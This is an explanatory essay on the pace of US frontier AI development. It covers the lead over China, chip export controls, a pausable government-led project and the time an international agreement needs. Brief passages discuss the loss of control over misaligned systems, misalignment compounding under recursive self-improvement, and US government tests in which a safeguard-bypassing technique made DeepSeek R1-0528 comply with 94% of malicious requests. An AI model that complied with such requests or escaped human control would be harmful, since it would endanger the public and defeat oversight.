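# How fast should US AI progress go? The race with China, government intervention and the time an international agreement needs

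## Why the pace of US progress divides strategies for advanced AI

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given time, comes from a small number of companies. Most are American, followed by Chinese companies. People planning for more advanced AI disagree about how fast the American companies should go. Some want them to advance as quickly as possible while the United States is ahead of China. Others want the US government to lead the effort, staying ahead but leaving itself time to intervene if the technology becomes dangerous. A third group wants an international agreement to stop or slow development, but negotiating and enforcing one would take time. These demands on the same few companies conflict, because faster progress helps those who want to win a race but leaves less time to negotiate an agreement.

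### Who builds frontier AI, and what it takes

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly statistical survey, lists 50 notable AI models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. These counts don't measure how good the models are. Strategy depends more on the lead, meaning the number of months a rival would need to reach the leader's current capability.

Developers train and run these models on large numbers of specialised chips. Both the chips and the processing they do are called compute. The world's stock of AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, to the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s (an Nvidia chip used as a standard unit), according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* chapter. Nvidia accounts for over 60% of it. The United States hosts 5,427 data centres, and a single Taiwanese foundry makes most of the AI chips inside them.

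Compute is probably the easiest input to frontier AI to withhold, because advanced chips are physical goods made in very few factories, while ideas cross borders through papers and people. The US government restricts China's access to compute through export controls, which limit the chips and chip-making tools that companies may sell there. The Biden administration imposed broad controls in October 2022 and closed loopholes in them a year later. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains that the later changes were meant to restrict both what China can buy and what it can manufacture.

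Under President Trump, the US has both loosened and tightened its controls on chip exports to China. In January, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), loosened them: officials now review licence applications for certain chips case by case instead of presuming denial. The bureau said its aim was to preserve American technological superiority, which is much the same reason others give for selling China nothing. In May, as Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* explains, the bureau confirmed that a separate licence requirement, based on where a buyer has its headquarters, still applies. Chinese companies can also rent American chips in other countries' data centres, so on 16 November the bureau issued a rule requiring overseas data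 centres that serve companies in China to identify their end users, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Sales to China of the most advanced American AI chips remain banned.

### Why governments want a lead

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all mental work. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all of it (though since September 2026 the White House has also used "super intelligence" for AI in general). Chatham House, a London think tank, describes AGI and superintelligence as the key goal of the competition between the United States and China, because the winner would gain a national advantage that rivals could not match. It notes that people frequently raise this as an objection to calls to slow down.

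Transformer's May 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces this belief through the Biden administration after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Officials grew worried that AGI was near and would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to impose their will on all others.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe how the US government could use better AI to gain power over other states, although they think the plan is reckless. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers have long warned about advanced AI. In this plan, the government tightens security at US AI companies and keeps chips from its rivals. It then uses AI systems to research and build better ones until it has superintelligence. If the superintelligence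 does what its makers intend, the government can use it to gain military, technological or economic dominance, shut down competing AI projects and perhaps force other nations into a US-led order. Each step can fail. For example, even a superintelligence might be unable to stop a nuclear-armed rival from striking back, in which case the lead would give the US much less power than the plan's supporters hope.

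Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, argues on grounds of both values and power that democracies must lead in AI. It says that authoritarian governments would otherwise shape the rules, and that the best models would enable them to automate repression on a large scale. Anthropic also stands to gain from restrictions on its Chinese competitors, though this does not refute its argument.

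Some policymakers in both countries do not see AI competition as a race to AGI. According to Transformer, several Trump administration officials doubt that AGI is close and define winning as getting the world to run on American technology, which is a reason to sell more chips abroad. Chinese policymakers seem to treat AI more like electricity than like a nuclear weapon. The AI+ Initiative, their fullest statement of national strategy, does not mention AGI. As of May 2026, the Chinese state had also made no concerted move to centralise compute, which a serious government push for AGI would require. If this reading is right, China has different priorities from a United States racing to build AGI, though an American sprint could change them.

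### Why haste could go wrong

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Existing methods are imperfect and may fail on systems that are smarter than the people who check them. Barnett and Scher wrote in 2025 that researchers could not properly inspect the underlying motivations of AI systems, and did not know how to do so even in principle. They think the necessary research may take decades. Developers in a race have less time to notice problems and a stronger incentive to ignore them.

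Recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the research that produces better AI, makes the question of pace more urgent. In its full form, a system would design its own successor without human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. People still chose which problems to work on. If AI systems took over that too, the supply of compute and the discovery of more efficient algorithms would set the pace. Anthropic warns that the rare misalignment in today's models could then compound as each generation builds the next.

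The prospect of faster AI improvement doesn't clearly favor either side of the debate about speed. Faster improvement makes each month of lead worth more, because the leader advances further in that time, and a country with more chips might pull ahead permanently. But it also means more of the dangerous steps happen each month, with less time to check each one.

One response is to use some of those months of lead to slow down and make systems safer before the rival catches up. Another is a coordinated slowdown, in which several leading developers or states reduce their pace under rules that each can check. A halt is an agreed, enforced stop to AI development above a set level of capability or compute. Coordinated slowdowns and halts both depend on verification, the means by which parties check that the others are keeping the agreement. Anthropic says that an effective slowdown would likely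 be a good thing, but that one which simply let the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe.

### When each strategy fits

*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (SammyDMartin, Bullock and Katzke, 2024), from the research group Convergence Analysis, compares three strategies for "transformative AI", meaning AI that could fully replace a remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task. Under cooperative development, national and international regulation gives trustworthy developers an edge, which they use to build and spread defensive AI (for instance, better protection against cyberattacks and engineered diseases) before dangerous systems become common. Under strategic advantage, the United States, perhaps with allies, takes over its AI companies, formally or in effect, and pushes to develop transformative AI first. Under a global moratorium,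 international control of large training runs and the chips they need slows or pauses development above a certain capability.

In their analysis, which of these strategies looks best depends on two unknowns. The first is how long AI will take to reach a stated level of capability. Forecasters' estimates of this, called timelines, differ by decades. The second is how hard alignment turns out to be. It is easy if today's techniques suffice, moderate if it takes methods that are still experimental, and very hard if it takes fundamentally new approaches or proves impossible. Their preferences are roughly as follows.

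| Alignment | Under 5 years | 5 to 20 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Strategic advantage; a moratorium if time is extremely short | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |
| Moderate | Strategic advantage or a moratorium | Cooperative development with stronger institutions; strategic advantage in some cases | Cooperative development |
| Very hard | Moratorium | Moratorium | Cooperative development |

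The corners of the table depend on how much time is left and how hard alignment is. Given decades, ordinary regulation and research can catch up with even a hard problem. When time is short and alignment is manageable, the main dangers are misuse and hostile rivals, and a single strong project can hold them off. When alignment is very hard, it does not matter who builds the system first, because nobody can control it. The paper calls this a "suicide race". Its example of an extremely short timeline was 2027, which was three years away at the time and is now next year.

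The authors made these judgements by assuming that all three strategies are feasible and that the reader has no prior preference among them. They do not think the strategies are equally feasible in practice. Cooperative development was closest to what Western governments were already doing in 2024, and the authors rated a moratorium the least likely to happen.

Two of their claims bear on the pace of US progress. The first is that a country can pursue strategic advantage too early. If powerful AI is still a long way off, a national push speeds up AI everywhere and worsens the rivalry without bringing a secure advantage any closer. If powerful AI is close, the country loses less by accelerating.

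The other claim is that cooperation is easier to abandon than racing. A government that begins with cooperative development can tighten its rules step by step into a moratorium, or centralise its AI effort if cooperation fails. A government that begins by racing will find it much harder to change course, because its rivals have started racing too and no longer trust it. SammyDMartin and colleagues therefore suggest that, under uncertainty, it may be prudent to start with the strategy that is easiest to leave. This is plausible, but the Cold War doesn't fit it well. The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control treaties in the middle of an arms race, and SammyDMartin and colleagues themselves cite those treaties as grounds for hope about a moratorium. The Cold War supports the weaker claim that racing can delay an agreement for a very long time without necessarily ruling it out.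 Anthropic observes that verification regimes such as the one for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty took decades to build.

Attempts to slow down can also backfire. SammyDMartin and colleagues think a moratorium that only partly works, and that holds back the most careful developers more than others, may be much worse than no attempt at all.

The Convergence paper's "strategic advantage" combines two approaches that are better kept apart: private acceleration, in which companies go fast and the government mostly stays out of the way, and a government-led project. Barnett and Scher separate them into a "Light-Touch" world, where chief executives and boards decide what to build, and a "US National Project", where government officials do. They rate the danger of losing control of AI as high in both cases. They put the risk of war at medium for private development and high for a national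 project, because private development alarms China less. However, the weak security of private development makes misuse and theft far more likely.

For the question of pace, the difference lies in who could stop. A national project that absorbed the other developers might extend the US lead and give itself what Barnett and Scher call "breathing room", and with fewer developers to coordinate, it could halt domestic work more easily. Several private companies in competition have no such authority over one another. Someone who wants America to go fast may therefore want either of two quite different things, and only one of them comes with a brake. (Whether officials would ever pull it is another matter.)

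### A simple sum

Simple arithmetic shows the trade-offs among speed, the lead and an agreement. The numbers are invented for illustration. Let A be the months from today until the leader reaches some dangerous capability, L its lead in months, and N the months from today that an international agreement needs. If the leader stops at that threshold and waits, the rival reaches it L months later, so the agreement is ready in time only if N is no more than A + L.

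With A = 24, L = 6 and N = 36, the deadline is month 30 and the agreement comes 6 months late. If faster US progress cuts A to 16 and raises L to 8, the lead grows, as advocates of speed promised, but the deadline moves up to month 24 and the agreement comes 12 months late.

The condition for success is N ≤ A + L, where A + L is the month in which the rival reaches the threshold. Faster US progress does not change that month by itself. If the rival kept to its old pace, cutting A by 8 months would add 8 months to L, leaving the deadline unchanged. In the example, L grows by only 2 months, so the example rests on an unstated assumption that faster US progress brings the rival to the threshold 6 months sooner. The table compares these cases and also shows what happens if the leader continues past the threshold, in which case the agreement must be ready by month A.

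| Case (N = 36) | A | L | Deadline if the leader stops | Months late if it stops | Months late if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 24 | 6 | 30 | 6 | 12 |
| Faster US progress, rival pulled along | 16 | 8 | 24 | 12 | 20 |
| Faster US progress, rival unaffected | 16 | 14 | 30 | 6 | 20 |

The bottom row is the best case for speed, but even there acceleration has a drawback. It moves months from before the threshold to after it, where they help only if the leader stops. The leader must also recognise the threshold on reaching it, and Barnett and Scher note that the field has no general method for determining the upper limit of a model's capabilities.

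The sum leaves out anything that changes the rival's speed, such as copying the leader's results. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, argues that knowledge leaks and that in AI, the leader's acceleration has often helped others catch up faster. In the extreme case, a rival that stole the finished model would cut L to almost nothing overnight.

Chip limits have the opposite effect. If they delayed the rival by 6 months in the starting case, L would be 12, the deadline would be month 36, and the agreement would be just in time. It is uncertain how long the delay would last, because China is working to make its own chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese plan, which some observers call "fast follow", that starts with catching up on chip production.

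N can also change. Governments that would need three years to agree on a treaty in calm times might need far less after an AI system caused a disaster. Faster progress could bring such a disaster sooner, but would leave less time to respond. SammyDMartin and colleagues suggest arranging a moratorium in advance, to take effect once AI systems cross an agreed line, such as the ability to replace human researchers. This preparation would shorten N even before any slowdown began.

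## The case for moving fast while the United States is ahead

Advocates of speed start from the lead that the United States has today and expect it to shrink. Their argument runs as follows.

1. American companies are ahead of Chinese companies in frontier AI.
2. They are ahead mainly because they have far more advanced chips.
3. This advantage is temporary. China will eventually make its own advanced chips, and it already has more electricity to run them.
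4. If powerful AI arrives soon, it will arrive while the United States leads. If it arrives in the late 2030s, it may not.
5. Delay therefore helps China, and the United States should move fast.

The first four steps describe the world and forecast its future. The fifth is a recommendation, and it depends on two more premises, that it matters a great deal who leads when powerful AI arrives and that the gain in position from moving fast is at least as large as the loss in safety. The researchers who worked out the forecasts in most detail accept them but reject the recommendation.

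### The compute arithmetic

The AI Futures Project is a research group that forecasts AI progress. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI begins to automate AI research and progress accelerates sharply in 2027 and 2028. China trails the United States by three to six months throughout the scenario. Many readers thought this underrated China, and the group answered them in *Why America Wins*.

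The group estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips, China about 15%, and all other countries 10%. It expected these shares to hold roughly steady through 2027, even if Chinese smuggling continued and Chinese factories expanded. That gives the United States a five-to-one advantage over China, but no single American company has a lead that large. Many companies share the American total, and the compute available to a single project is what matters. Google probably had the most of any American company, with about 15% of the world's advanced compute, though it did not use all of it for AI. OpenAI had 5–10%, and DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, had barely 1%.

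In the scenario, China starts pooling its compute in 2026. It owns 15% of the world's compute and soon gives a single national project 10% of the world total. American compute stays divided among companies, although the leading company's share of the world total grows to 15–20%. The leading American project then has only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the Chinese one. The last two rows of the table apply the same arithmetic to cases the group did not calculate.

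| Comparison | US share of world compute | Chinese share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole countries | 75% | 15% | 5 |
| Google and DeepSeek, 2025 | about 15% | about 1% | about 15 |
| Scenario: leading US company and Chinese national project | 15–20% | 10% | 1.5–2 |
| China pools everything it has | 15–20% | 15% | 1–1.3 |
| Both countries pool two-thirds of what they have | 50% | 10% | 5 |

So the lead in the scenario depends at least as much on how each country organises its chips as on how many it owns. The group made assumptions that favour China, namely that Washington enforces its chip rules poorly and that China centralises its chips quickly and almost completely while American companies barely combine theirs. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the American lead is larger. The group also tentatively estimated that US controls make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies,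 which were spending about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies in 2025.

China can't quickly escape this position by making its own chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the best ones using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, a way of printing very fine circuits with machines that only the Dutch company ASML has built. Huawei designs chips almost as good as Nvidia's H100, but in 2025 it still depended on TSMC for the advanced wafers inside them, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was far behind. The AI Futures Project thought China might produce significant numbers of homegrown chips in the early 2030s if American enforcement stayed mediocre. Strict enforcement that also covered equipment and components could delay China's independence in chipmaking until the late 2030s.

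Electricity is China's clearest advantage. According to the energy analyst David Fishman, cited in Fortune (2026), China adds more electricity demand every year than Germany consumes in total, and its reserve margin, the spare capacity in its grid, has never dipped below 80%. In *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI* (Ostrovsky, 2026), the chip historian Chris Miller calls energy the key input in which the United States is least competitive. But the AI Futures Project expects American companies to find enough electricity through 2028, and spare power is of little use to China for AI until it has more chips.

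Chinese talent could also erode the US lead, because better algorithms can make up for fewer chips. China graduates twice as many PhDs in science and engineering as the United States. The AI Futures Project replies that ideas leak between countries, that America recruits from the whole world, and that researchers need compute to test their ideas. In its model, a research workforce 1,000 times larger, with every worker as good as today's best, speeds up progress only 25-fold. The project concludes that a Chinese talent advantage of two to four times "barely even registers".

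This seems too strong. If progress rises as a fixed power of the workforce, those figures imply an exponent of about 0.47, and a two- to fourfold advantage would make progress 1.4 to 1.9 times as fast. The real effect could be smaller, because the AI workers in the model are better as well as more numerous. It could also be larger, because the first additions to a workforce usually help the most. Either way, talent deserves more weight than the group gives it.

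The AI Futures Project has since checked its forecasts in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which puts China's share of compute at about 12% and finds no sign that Beijing has consolidated its AI projects. It also cites an index of many benchmarks on which China is about four months behind, though the forecasters suspect that the index understates the gap. By that measure, the gap is roughly as small as the scenario predicted, but without the centralisation that was supposed to keep it small. Perhaps copying and efficient design kept it small instead.

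The case for moving fast depends on powerful AI arriving soon. If the rapid acceleration comes only in the 2030s, the AI Futures Project agrees that China will be in a strong position. The group's forecasts have mostly moved earlier. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), executive director Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. But another of its forecasters gave that milestone only a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030, even if nobody slows AI down, which leaves a 40% chance that it arrives later, when the American advantage in chips may already be fading.

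The AI Futures Project still did not recommend racing. It wrote that misalignment worried it most, and that it "would be happiest if America and China stopped racing" and agreed on an international framework. Its later scenario, *AI 2040*, recommends that the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. For people who care more about the rivalry with China, the group recommended enforcing the chip controls. It thought weak enforcement would leave America with a slight lead in 2027 and almost none by 2030, while strong enforcement could preserve a large lead to 2035 and beyond.

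### Who draws the conclusion

The main official statement of the case for speed is the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The government's website for the *AI Action Plan* declares that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" and that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards. The plan has three pillars:

- **Innovation.** Agencies should repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI, and should take a state's AI regulations into account when they award AI-related funding.
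- **Infrastructure.** The government should shorten environmental reviews for data centres, offer federal land for them and expand the electric grid. American energy capacity, the plan says, has stagnated since the 1970s while China has built rapidly.
- **Diplomacy and security.** The United States should sell its chips, models and software to allies while tightening the controls that keep chips and chip-making parts from its adversaries.

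The plan also calls for research on why models behave as they do. It wants the government to test whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, partly because the risks in American models probably show what foreign adversaries will have "in the near future". That expectation is hard to reconcile with the hope of a lasting lead. If dangerous abilities reach China soon after they appear in America, faster American progress brings them to both countries sooner.

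Some officials go further than the plan. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, quoted in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), ordered the military to integrate AI into various systems and said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment. In a Harvard debate summarised in the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy*, students defending the administration's strategy argued that technological inferiority is the most dangerous risk, so an imperfect strategy today is better than a perfect one tomorrow. Their opponents answered that speed brings no security without the authorities, requirements and supply chains to make use of it.

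Anthropic's *2028* (2026) reaches a narrower conclusion. The company expects transformative AI by 2028 and describes two versions of that year. In one, the United States is 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by putting them to use faster. Anthropic thinks policy choices in 2026 will largely decide which version comes true. It cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei produces 4% as much total processing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites a study estimating that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions.

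Anthropic recommends closing the loopholes in export controls, stopping Chinese companies from copying American models, and promoting American AI abroad. None of these measures requires American companies to build more capable models faster. The paper is mainly an argument for a larger lead, and it supports a faster pace only on the added assumption that the United States would otherwise lose its lead.

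In *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (2025), Joseph Webster of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, divides people who work on AI and national security into three camps. He counts Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei among the sprinters, along with Sam Altman and Elon Musk, and thinks most experts in the United States and China are marathoners.

| Camp | What it expects | What the US should do | What happens if it is wrong |
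|---|---|---|---|
| Sprinters | AGI soon, with a lasting and perhaps permanent advantage for whoever gets it first | Build data centres and power plants at once, hoard chips, and put AI ahead of new fighters and submarines | The US wastes hundreds of billions of dollars while China cements its industrial strength |
| Marathoners | Uneven progress from sector to sector, with no AGI by 2030 and possibly none ever | Spread AI through the economy, control costs, and invest in energy and alliances | The US starts its sprint late, though it can prepare in advance |
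| Sceptics | AGI decades away, if it arrives at all | Pay for AI only where the benefits are beyond dispute, and buy more ships and long-range weapons | The US falls behind in a potentially decisive technology |

Webster favours the marathon for now because the government can scale that strategy up or down as evidence arrives. When he wrote this in August 2025, he thought AGI was unlikely in the near term. That judgement now looks less reliable. Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model helped the makers of the Firefox browser fix more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025.

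Sprinters and marathoners can both call for speed, but sprinters mean training more capable models sooner, while marathoners mean getting businesses and government agencies to use existing models. Spreading the use of existing models does much less to bring dangerous capabilities closer than training more capable ones.

### Speeding up America and slowing down China

Advocates of speed often present domestic acceleration and export controls as parts of one programme, but they have different effects on the time available. In the earlier sum, faster American work cut A, the months until the leader reaches a dangerous capability, while chip limits raised L, the length of the lead, and so pushed back A + L, the deadline for an agreement. (Export controls may also shorten A slightly, because an American company will probably buy the chip that Nvidia cannot sell in China.)

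Some people support one policy without the other. The AI Futures Project wants strict chip controls but would rather nobody raced. *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, a paper from the consultancy American Global Strategies, takes nearly the opposite view. It calls for low taxes, rapid permitting and sweeping deregulation at home, but warns that attempts to slow China are likely to be counterproductive. It argues that export controls on general-purpose AI technology may already no longer be useful, because American companies lose sales while Chinese companies develop substitutes. This combination is the least favourable for an agreement because it shortens A and does nothing to hold China back.

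Critics say export controls backfire. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, replied to Anthropic in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He warns that controls may push China to build its own high-end chip industry sooner and to arrange its supply chains so that future controls can't affect them. This matters much more if AI takes ten years to transform the world than if it takes two. Ding adds that stricter controls will undermine cooperation on AI safety, including any agreement that relies on checking chips.

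Anthropic answers that Beijing launched its main semiconductor programmes years before the export controls and still cannot make enough advanced chips. This shows that China would have sought independence anyway, but the controls may still have increased its effort, since a government that has lost its supplier has an obvious reason to spend more on a replacement.

A shortage of chips can also push Chinese companies to use compute more efficiently. Chan, in testimony to the House committee on China, describes several of their methods. One is to activate only part of a model for each piece of text, so that a large model needs less compute to run. DeepSeek has also developed a version of attention that needs less compute and memory. Attention is the mechanism by which a model relates the words in a text to one another. Anthropic replies that efficiency multiplies compute but cannot replace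 it, and that a company needs compute to discover efficient methods. Both points are sound, but efficient methods also spread, and a company that learns to use less compute keeps that skill when it gets more chips.

### Whether a faster leader pulls its rival along

The value of domestic acceleration depends on how much of it China shares. If faster work brings the American date forward by x months and China gains a fraction s of this, then A falls by x, L grows by (1 − s)x, and the deadline A + L comes sx months sooner. In the earlier example x was 8 and s was 0.75, so the lead grew by 2 months and the deadline came 6 months sooner. The lead grows by the full x months if s is 0, stays the same if s is 1, and shrinks if s is above 1.

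Arbel and Tokson, two American law professors, think s is high and give several examples of how knowledge leaks. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek built smaller versions of its R1 model on Llama, which Meta had released for anyone to download. Chinese companies also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic has documented more than 16 million exchanges with its models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it attributes to DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies. Spies could take more, and Arbel and Tokson point out that AI models are easier to steal than nuclear secrets because they sit in networked, privately owned data centres.

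Their most interesting example involves no copying. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which improved its answers by doing more computation before giving them. OpenAI said little about how o1 did this, but the release showed that the approach worked at scale, so competitors knew what to pursue. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Arbel and Tokson argue that o1 also moved the contest from chips, where America was strong, to algorithms, where Chinese researchers could innovate. If they are right, s was above 1 in this case. But nobody knows when DeepSeek would have built a reasoning model without o1, so we can't calculate s from the four months between the releases.

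*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) offers broader evidence that leads in AI don't last. It cites Stanford figures in which the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 9.26% in January 2024 to 1.70% in February 2025, despite a roughly tenfold American advantage in computing infrastructure. But percentage gaps on tests are a poor measure of lead time, because they shrink whenever both countries' models approach the maximum score, even if the follower remains as many months behind. Abiri also mentions the claim that DeepSeek matched o1 for only $6 million, but concedes that the full cost was probably much higher. The AI Futures Project puts the full cost closer to $1.6 billion and says that DeepSeek bought many of its chips shortly before the export controls took effect.

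Advocates of speed can accept that knowledge leaks and propose ways to stop it. Anthropic wants Congress to make distillation attacks clearly illegal, and it wants American companies to share information about them. It says tighter chip controls would also help, because distilling a model effectively takes a certain amount of compute. The policy researcher Lennart Heim told Ostrovsky that he would expect a bigger gap between American and Chinese models without distillation. But the AI Futures Project thinks many researchers would quit if a government imposed strict secrecy by moving them to a military base and banning their phones.

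A company can also limit leaks by keeping its best model to itself. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026, and the AI Futures Project judged later that year that China probably had nothing comparable, although a four-month gap implied that it should. This is a single case and the judgement is tentative, but if the pattern holds, releasing models slowly would lower s even if research stayed rapid. Outsiders would also know less about what the leader had built.

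How fast the United States moves can also affect China's motives. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a repost of an essay by Sullivan and Feldman, suggests that whether China races or holds back will depend partly on how fast it thinks AI is advancing and how hard it would be to catch up. Rapid American progress might convince China that catching up is hopeless, or that it must start at once.

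### Whether there is a finish line

Arbel and Tokson also object to the idea that anyone can win an AI race. Unlike the space race, which ended with the Moon landing, AI has no endpoint, and rivals have historically acquired each other's weapons before long. They argue that a country could win a military AI race permanently only by disabling its competitor, which for the United States would mean conquering China, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation. If officials intend this, they should say so, because most people don't take "winning the race" to mean that. Being first in the market brings no lasting dominance either, because customers switch easily between models.

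Anthropic partly agrees with the objection. It says the word "race" wrongly implies a finish line, and it describes an ongoing contest instead. The objection therefore doesn't undermine Anthropic's main claim, that a lead is worth having for as long as it lasts. But it does make staying ahead less urgent, because a country that falls behind for a year can recover if the contest never ends.

Advocates of moving fast reply that recursive self-improvement could make a temporary lead decisive. Anthropic expects an advantage in compute to become an advantage in algorithms, as AI systems help to build their successors. Arbel and Tokson doubt that the lead would be decisive. They argue that returns to technology usually diminish and that the bottleneck will move to hardware, industry and electricity, where China may be stronger. In their view, China would catch up soon after its own systems began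 to improve themselves.

That conclusion depends on how AI capabilities grow. Suppose that systems in both countries double in capability every three months once they start improving themselves, and that China starts six months after America. American systems then remain four times as capable for as long as the doubling continues. If each doubling takes longer than the one before, the ratio falls back towards one. Neither case gives America a permanent victory unless it does something irreversible while it is ahead, such as disabling China's AI projects. That possibility again raises Arbel and Tokson's question about what winning means, and the risk that China would strike first to prevent such an act.

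Anthropic says that a government could deploy a new military capability in weeks. Ding doubts that a lead in capability would turn into power so quickly. He writes in ChinAI that electricity took decades to transform armed forces, mostly by changing communications, transport and logistics. Even at OpenAI, a team of three engineers whose AI wrote all of their code spent every Friday for a time cleaning up its poor work. Ding adds that Amodei predicted in January 2025 that transformative AI would arrive in 2026 or 2027, but Anthropic now expects it in 2028.

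A reader objected in a comment on the post that Ding was not taking seriously the prospect of massive improvement in a short time. The objection is reasonable, because AI, unlike electricity, may be able to do much of the work of reorganising an office or an army. Ding's history is better evidence about AI that people must fit into existing institutions than about AI that can replace many of the people in them. If Ding is right, though, the United States loses little by taking longer over each model.

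### What safety rules cost in speed

Even if a lead is valuable, removing safety rules may not be a good way to get one. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls that policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and rejects the three assumptions he says it rests on: that extra speed produces a lasting lead, that oversight slows developers considerably, and that the security gained outweighs the new dangers.

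He addresses the burden of oversight by citing a US government pilot of a voluntary framework for managing AI risk, in which 67% of the participating companies said that it streamlined their internal reviews. He also points to Britain's regulatory sandbox for financial technology, where companies test products under supervision. Participants' funding rose by 15%. China has had its own binding regulations on generative AI since 2023, and a mandatory security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot by roughly six months.

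The evidence from risk management and finance shows that light, clear rules need not slow companies down. We can infer little from it about rules strict enough to stop a dangerous training run, which would delay companies by design. The Baidu example undermines the claim that regulation burdens American companies but not Chinese ones. But a six-month delay would use up the entire American lead in *AI 2027*, so advocates of speed have reason to fear a badly designed review. Abiri notes that most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks, once regulators had standardised the paperwork.

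Anthropic agrees with Arbel and Tokson that a close race discourages careful testing, but concludes that America therefore needs a bigger lead. It adds that Chinese models have weaker safeguards. In US government tests using a common technique for bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models.

A lead of 12 to 24 months over China would relieve the pressure from Chinese competitors, but American companies would still be racing one another. Arbel and Tokson observe that the leading developers change places on the leaderboards every month. A company that used the lead to test its systems for an extra six months could fall behind an American rival.

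## The case for a government-led effort that stays ahead but can stop

A government with authority over every leading American developer could make them all wait at the same time, so that none lost ground to the others. Supporters of a government-led effort want the United States to keep China behind, then use part of that lead to wait before the most dangerous stage while the government works out what the systems can do, secures them and, if necessary, stops the work.

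This approach requires both moving fast and being able to stop. A country with no lead can't pause without letting its rival overtake it, and a long lead adds no safety if nobody can order a stop. In the earlier sum, L must be large by the time the leader reaches the dangerous capability, and whoever is in charge must be willing to stop there.

### Aschenbrenner's project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a government-led effort in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. In chapter IV, *The Project*, he predicts that the US government will take charge of building superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. He calls this mainly a prediction, but he also thinks government control is the least bad option.

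He first argues that start-ups can't protect their models from theft by Chinese intelligence, because that would take extreme vetting, constant monitoring of researchers and physical protection of data centres, some of which only a government can provide. He also doesn't want a chief executive to command what may be the most powerful weapon in existence. Finally, he points out that companies would have to coordinate to slow down, although each has a commercial reason to keep going.

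Aschenbrenner thinks regulation suits a slower technology. He imagines a year in which the situation changes every week. Tests of a model's alignment give ambiguous results, and officials consider delaying the next training run by three months. Then they learn that China has stolen the current model and is racing ahead with it. He isn't confident that a government would handle this well, but he trusts start-ups less.

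The project Aschenbrenner expects might be a joint venture between cloud companies, AI developers and the government, resembling the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing. It need not be a nationalised industry. The leading developers would merge more or less "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Congress knew nothing of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, but Aschenbrenner wants it involved this time and suggests that the Senate confirm key officials.

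*The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, explains that a lead would let the project pause for six months during an "intelligence explosion", the chapter's term for very rapid recursive self-improvement, or move much of its compute from making systems more capable to aligning them. A six-month pause would leave the United States 18 months ahead if it started with a two-year lead, but four months behind China if it started with a two-month lead, in which case probably nobody would order the pause.

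Aschenbrenner has little faith in a treaty signed before America has clearly won. He argues that the nuclear cuts of the 1980s were stable because each side kept thousands of weapons, so cheating would have gained little. By contrast, if a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a country could win by running a crash programme in secret. He would therefore wait until China was certain to lose, then offer it non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for safety rules and limits on proliferation. But China would have the most reason to attack American data centres at that point. He recognises this danger but hopes a wide enough lead would persuade China to negotiate.

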